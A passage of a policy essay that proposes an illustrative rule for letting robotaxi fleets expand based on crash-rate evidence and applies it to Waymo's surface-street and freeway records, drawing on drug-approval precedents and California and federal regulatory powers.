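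A regulator could treat robotaxis similarly, allowing expansion based on the evidence about serious injuries while requiring the operator to keep collecting evidence about deaths. This follow-up should be easier for a robotaxi operator than for a drug company, which has to recruit patients for a new trial. A fleet produces the evidence as it operates, as long as someone records its miles and crashes.

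Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, shows what can go wrong when a trial stops early. Investigators ended its main trial after enrolling 463 women because the drug appeared to work. About 36% of the women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2011. A follow-up trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, found no benefit, though the manufacturer argued that these women had been at lower risk to begin with. The FDA did not withdraw approval until April 2023.

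Makena stayed on the market for 12 years, four of them after the disappointing result. Congress has since let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and has given it a quicker way to withdraw approval. A conditional permit for robotaxis would need similar written terms, including a deadline for the operator to show its results and what happens if it can't. Otherwise the operator has little reason to hurry, and people who have come to depend on the service will object to losing it.

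### People who never enrolled

Volunteers in a drug trial agree to its risks, and Waymo's passengers choose to get in, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers don't choose to share the road with its cars. For example, Teoh and colleagues mention a crash in which a Waymo hit a 9-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Federal investigators are examining the crash.

I don't think the lack of individual consent is a good reason to keep driverless cars off the road, because requiring it would give every resident a veto over every new vehicle. Nobody asks pedestrians to consent to human drivers either, including newly licensed 16-year-olds. People outside the cars also seem to benefit a great deal, since Waymo's crashes that injure pedestrians are 93% below the human benchmark.

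The harder problem is that the people hurt may not be the ones who would have been hurt otherwise. Early airbags, for example, endangered some people who were sitting in the wrong position. By 2009 airbags had killed about 320 people, according to figures that Scanlon and colleagues cite, and by 2017 they had saved about 50,000. Most people would accept that trade, but it was still right to redesign the airbags, and the lives saved would have been a poor reason not to.

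In emergencies such as cardiac arrest, the FDA allows some trials to enroll unconscious patients who can't consent but stand to benefit. The researchers must first consult the local community and tell the public about the trial's risks, and an independent data monitoring committee must oversee the trial. A robotaxi regulator could adopt all three safeguards. Local consultation would matter more if it could change details such as where the cars stop or which streets they avoid. In 2023, the state approved an expansion of driverless taxi service in San Francisco despite opposition from city officials.

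### An illustrative expansion rule

The rule below only illustrates how these ideas could fit together. No regulator uses it, and the numbers would need debate before one did.

1. **Endpoint and benchmark.** The endpoint is crashes with serious injury or worse per mile, regardless of fault. The regulator publishes separate human benchmarks for surface streets and freeways before the fleet drives the miles that it will judge.
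2. **Evidence of benefit.** An anytime-valid upper limit on the rate ratio must be below 0.5 before the fleet may expand. Serious crashes are too rare to judge a new fleet, so it may use injury crashes for its first 75 million miles.
3. **Growth limit.** Weekly mileage on each type of road may at most double every six months. A new operator, or an established one on a new type of road, starts with a cap of 250,000 miles a week.
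4. **Harm trigger.** Growth stops for a review if the evidence that the injury-crash rate has doubled from the fleet's own past rate reaches 10. It also stops if the cars repeat a dangerous behavior after the operator has reported fixing it, even if nobody has been hurt.
5. **Partial reset.** After a major software update, earlier miles count at 10% of their value. The operator installs each update on a small part of the fleet first.
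6. **Independent committee.** Experts with no financial ties to the operator see the crash videos, police reports and software release records. They can refuse an increase that the numbers would allow, but they can't approve one that the numbers don't support.

The upper limit comes from the same evidence formula as before. To test whether the fleet's rate is at least R times the human one, we replace E with R × E, keep r at 0.5, and find the value of R at which the evidence reaches 20:

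**upper limit = 2(ln 20 + x ln 2) / E ≈ (6.0 + 1.4x) / E**

Here x is again the fleet's crash count, and E is the count the benchmark predicts. Requiring a limit below 0.5 provides a safety factor of two in case the benchmark is too high.

A new operator as safe as Waymo would need about 6.3 million miles on surface streets to pass the test based on injury crashes. At the starting cap, that would take about six months. An operator whose cars were only 30% safer than human drivers would probably never pass. This is a drawback of the rule because such cars could still save lives, according to RAND's model. The regulator could set a less demanding limit for a company with a reliable benchmark.

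### Waymo's surface streets

On surface streets, Waymo has had about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. The upper limit on its rate ratio is about 0.18, well below 0.5. Even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the limit would be 0.35 and Waymo would still pass. The evidence on deaths remains inconclusive, with an upper limit of about 1.5, so the regulator would allow each increase only if follow-up continued.

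The growth limit would barely affect Waymo at present. Its quarterly mileage rose by about 16% between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while the rule would allow 100% over the same period. The limit would have slowed Waymo slightly in earlier years, since Abdelhalim found that its California mileage grew by about 15% a month on average, a rate that doubles mileage in five months. A company that doubled every six months from Waymo's current mileage would reach 1% of American driving in less than four years and 10% in a little over five. That is faster than the optimistic JAMA Surgery forecast, so the limit would hardly slow the saving of lives.

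After a major update, with the earlier record counted at 10%, Waymo would need about 33 million miles without a serious crash to pass again, or roughly eight weeks of driving. One serious crash would extend that to about 12 weeks. Either wait would fit within the six months between increases, but several major updates in quick succession could block expansion altogether. The committee would have to decide whether the updates were one change released in parts.

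Waymo had about 27 injury crashes from April through June 2026, fewer than the 36 predicted from its earlier rate, so they don't set off the harm trigger. But the federal inquiry into whether its school-bus fix failed would prompt a review. Freezing growth would do little to protect children, because the cars already on the road would keep passing stopped school buses. The committee could instead recommend keeping the cars away from bus stops at the start and end of the school day until the software passed repeated tests. This would protect children without losing the benefit of the cars driving elsewhere.

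### Waymo's freeways

The result is different for freeways. Waymo has not published a freeway crash comparison, so an upper limit can't be calculated, and its surface-street record is not a substitute. When Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, the rule would have limited it to 250,000 freeway miles a week. The repeated drives into closed lanes after its June 2026 update would then have set off the harm trigger, even without a crash. California's suspension is stricter than a freeze on growth, but it is consistent with the rule because it halts one dangerous use of the cars.

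To expand after returning to freeways, Waymo would need to drive enough miles there to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Its researchers have already published human benchmarks for freeways, so it still needs only its own freeway mileage and crash data. Human drivers have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets. If their injury-crash rate on freeways were a third of their city-street rate, a fleet with Waymo's surface-street advantage would need about 19 million freeway miles to pass, which would take nearly a year and a half at the starting cap. A regulator might reasonably raise the cap once the cars had shown they could handle construction zones, because such a long wait could lead to avoidable deaths if the cars turn out to be safer than human drivers on freeways.

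### Who could apply such a rule

NHTSA couldn't impose this rule under its traditional powers, because it has no general power to limit how many compliant robotaxis a company operates. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency doesn't license a model before it goes on the road. It can investigate defects and order recalls, and it has more control over vehicles that need an exemption from the standards, such as those without a steering wheel.

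California is much better placed. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permits for driverless cars, sets the conditions in which they may drive, and can suspend or restrict them, as it did on freeways. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the department also asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately authorizes companies to carry passengers. The two agencies could apply most of the rule through permit conditions, though they would need to coordinate and might need new regulations.

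The CPUC also collects mileage through its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, which requires companies in its autonomous passenger programs to submit verified figures for each vehicle every quarter. Abdelhalim found the public versions heavily redacted because the companies claim confidentiality, but monthly totals remain visible. These totals are enough to estimate a rough crash rate, but not to compare it with the human crash rate on the same streets.

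Companies still face no national requirement to report mileage. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, want every developer to release it even if the government doesn't require it. The recommendation is sound, although it would put pressure on Waymo's competitors and require little of Waymo, which already releases its mileage. The researchers also want companies to publish their benchmarks early and choose reporting periods before analyzing the data, so that nobody can report only the flattering results.

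Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute have the most practical list of reforms. They consider reading crash accounts by hand unsustainable as fleets grow. They propose mandatory mileage reports by month and location, with driverless miles kept separate from supervised ones. They would have NHTSA identify one up-to-date record for each crash, stop companies from redacting entire accounts, and use the same injury scale as police. The federal form should also record whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before the impact.

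NHTSA should first add mileage to its crash-reporting order, which it has already amended three times. This would let outsiders calculate crash rates for Tesla and Zoox as well as Waymo. The injury scale also matters, because the current federal categories don't match the police ones, so Waymo has to request a police report before it can count a crash as serious.
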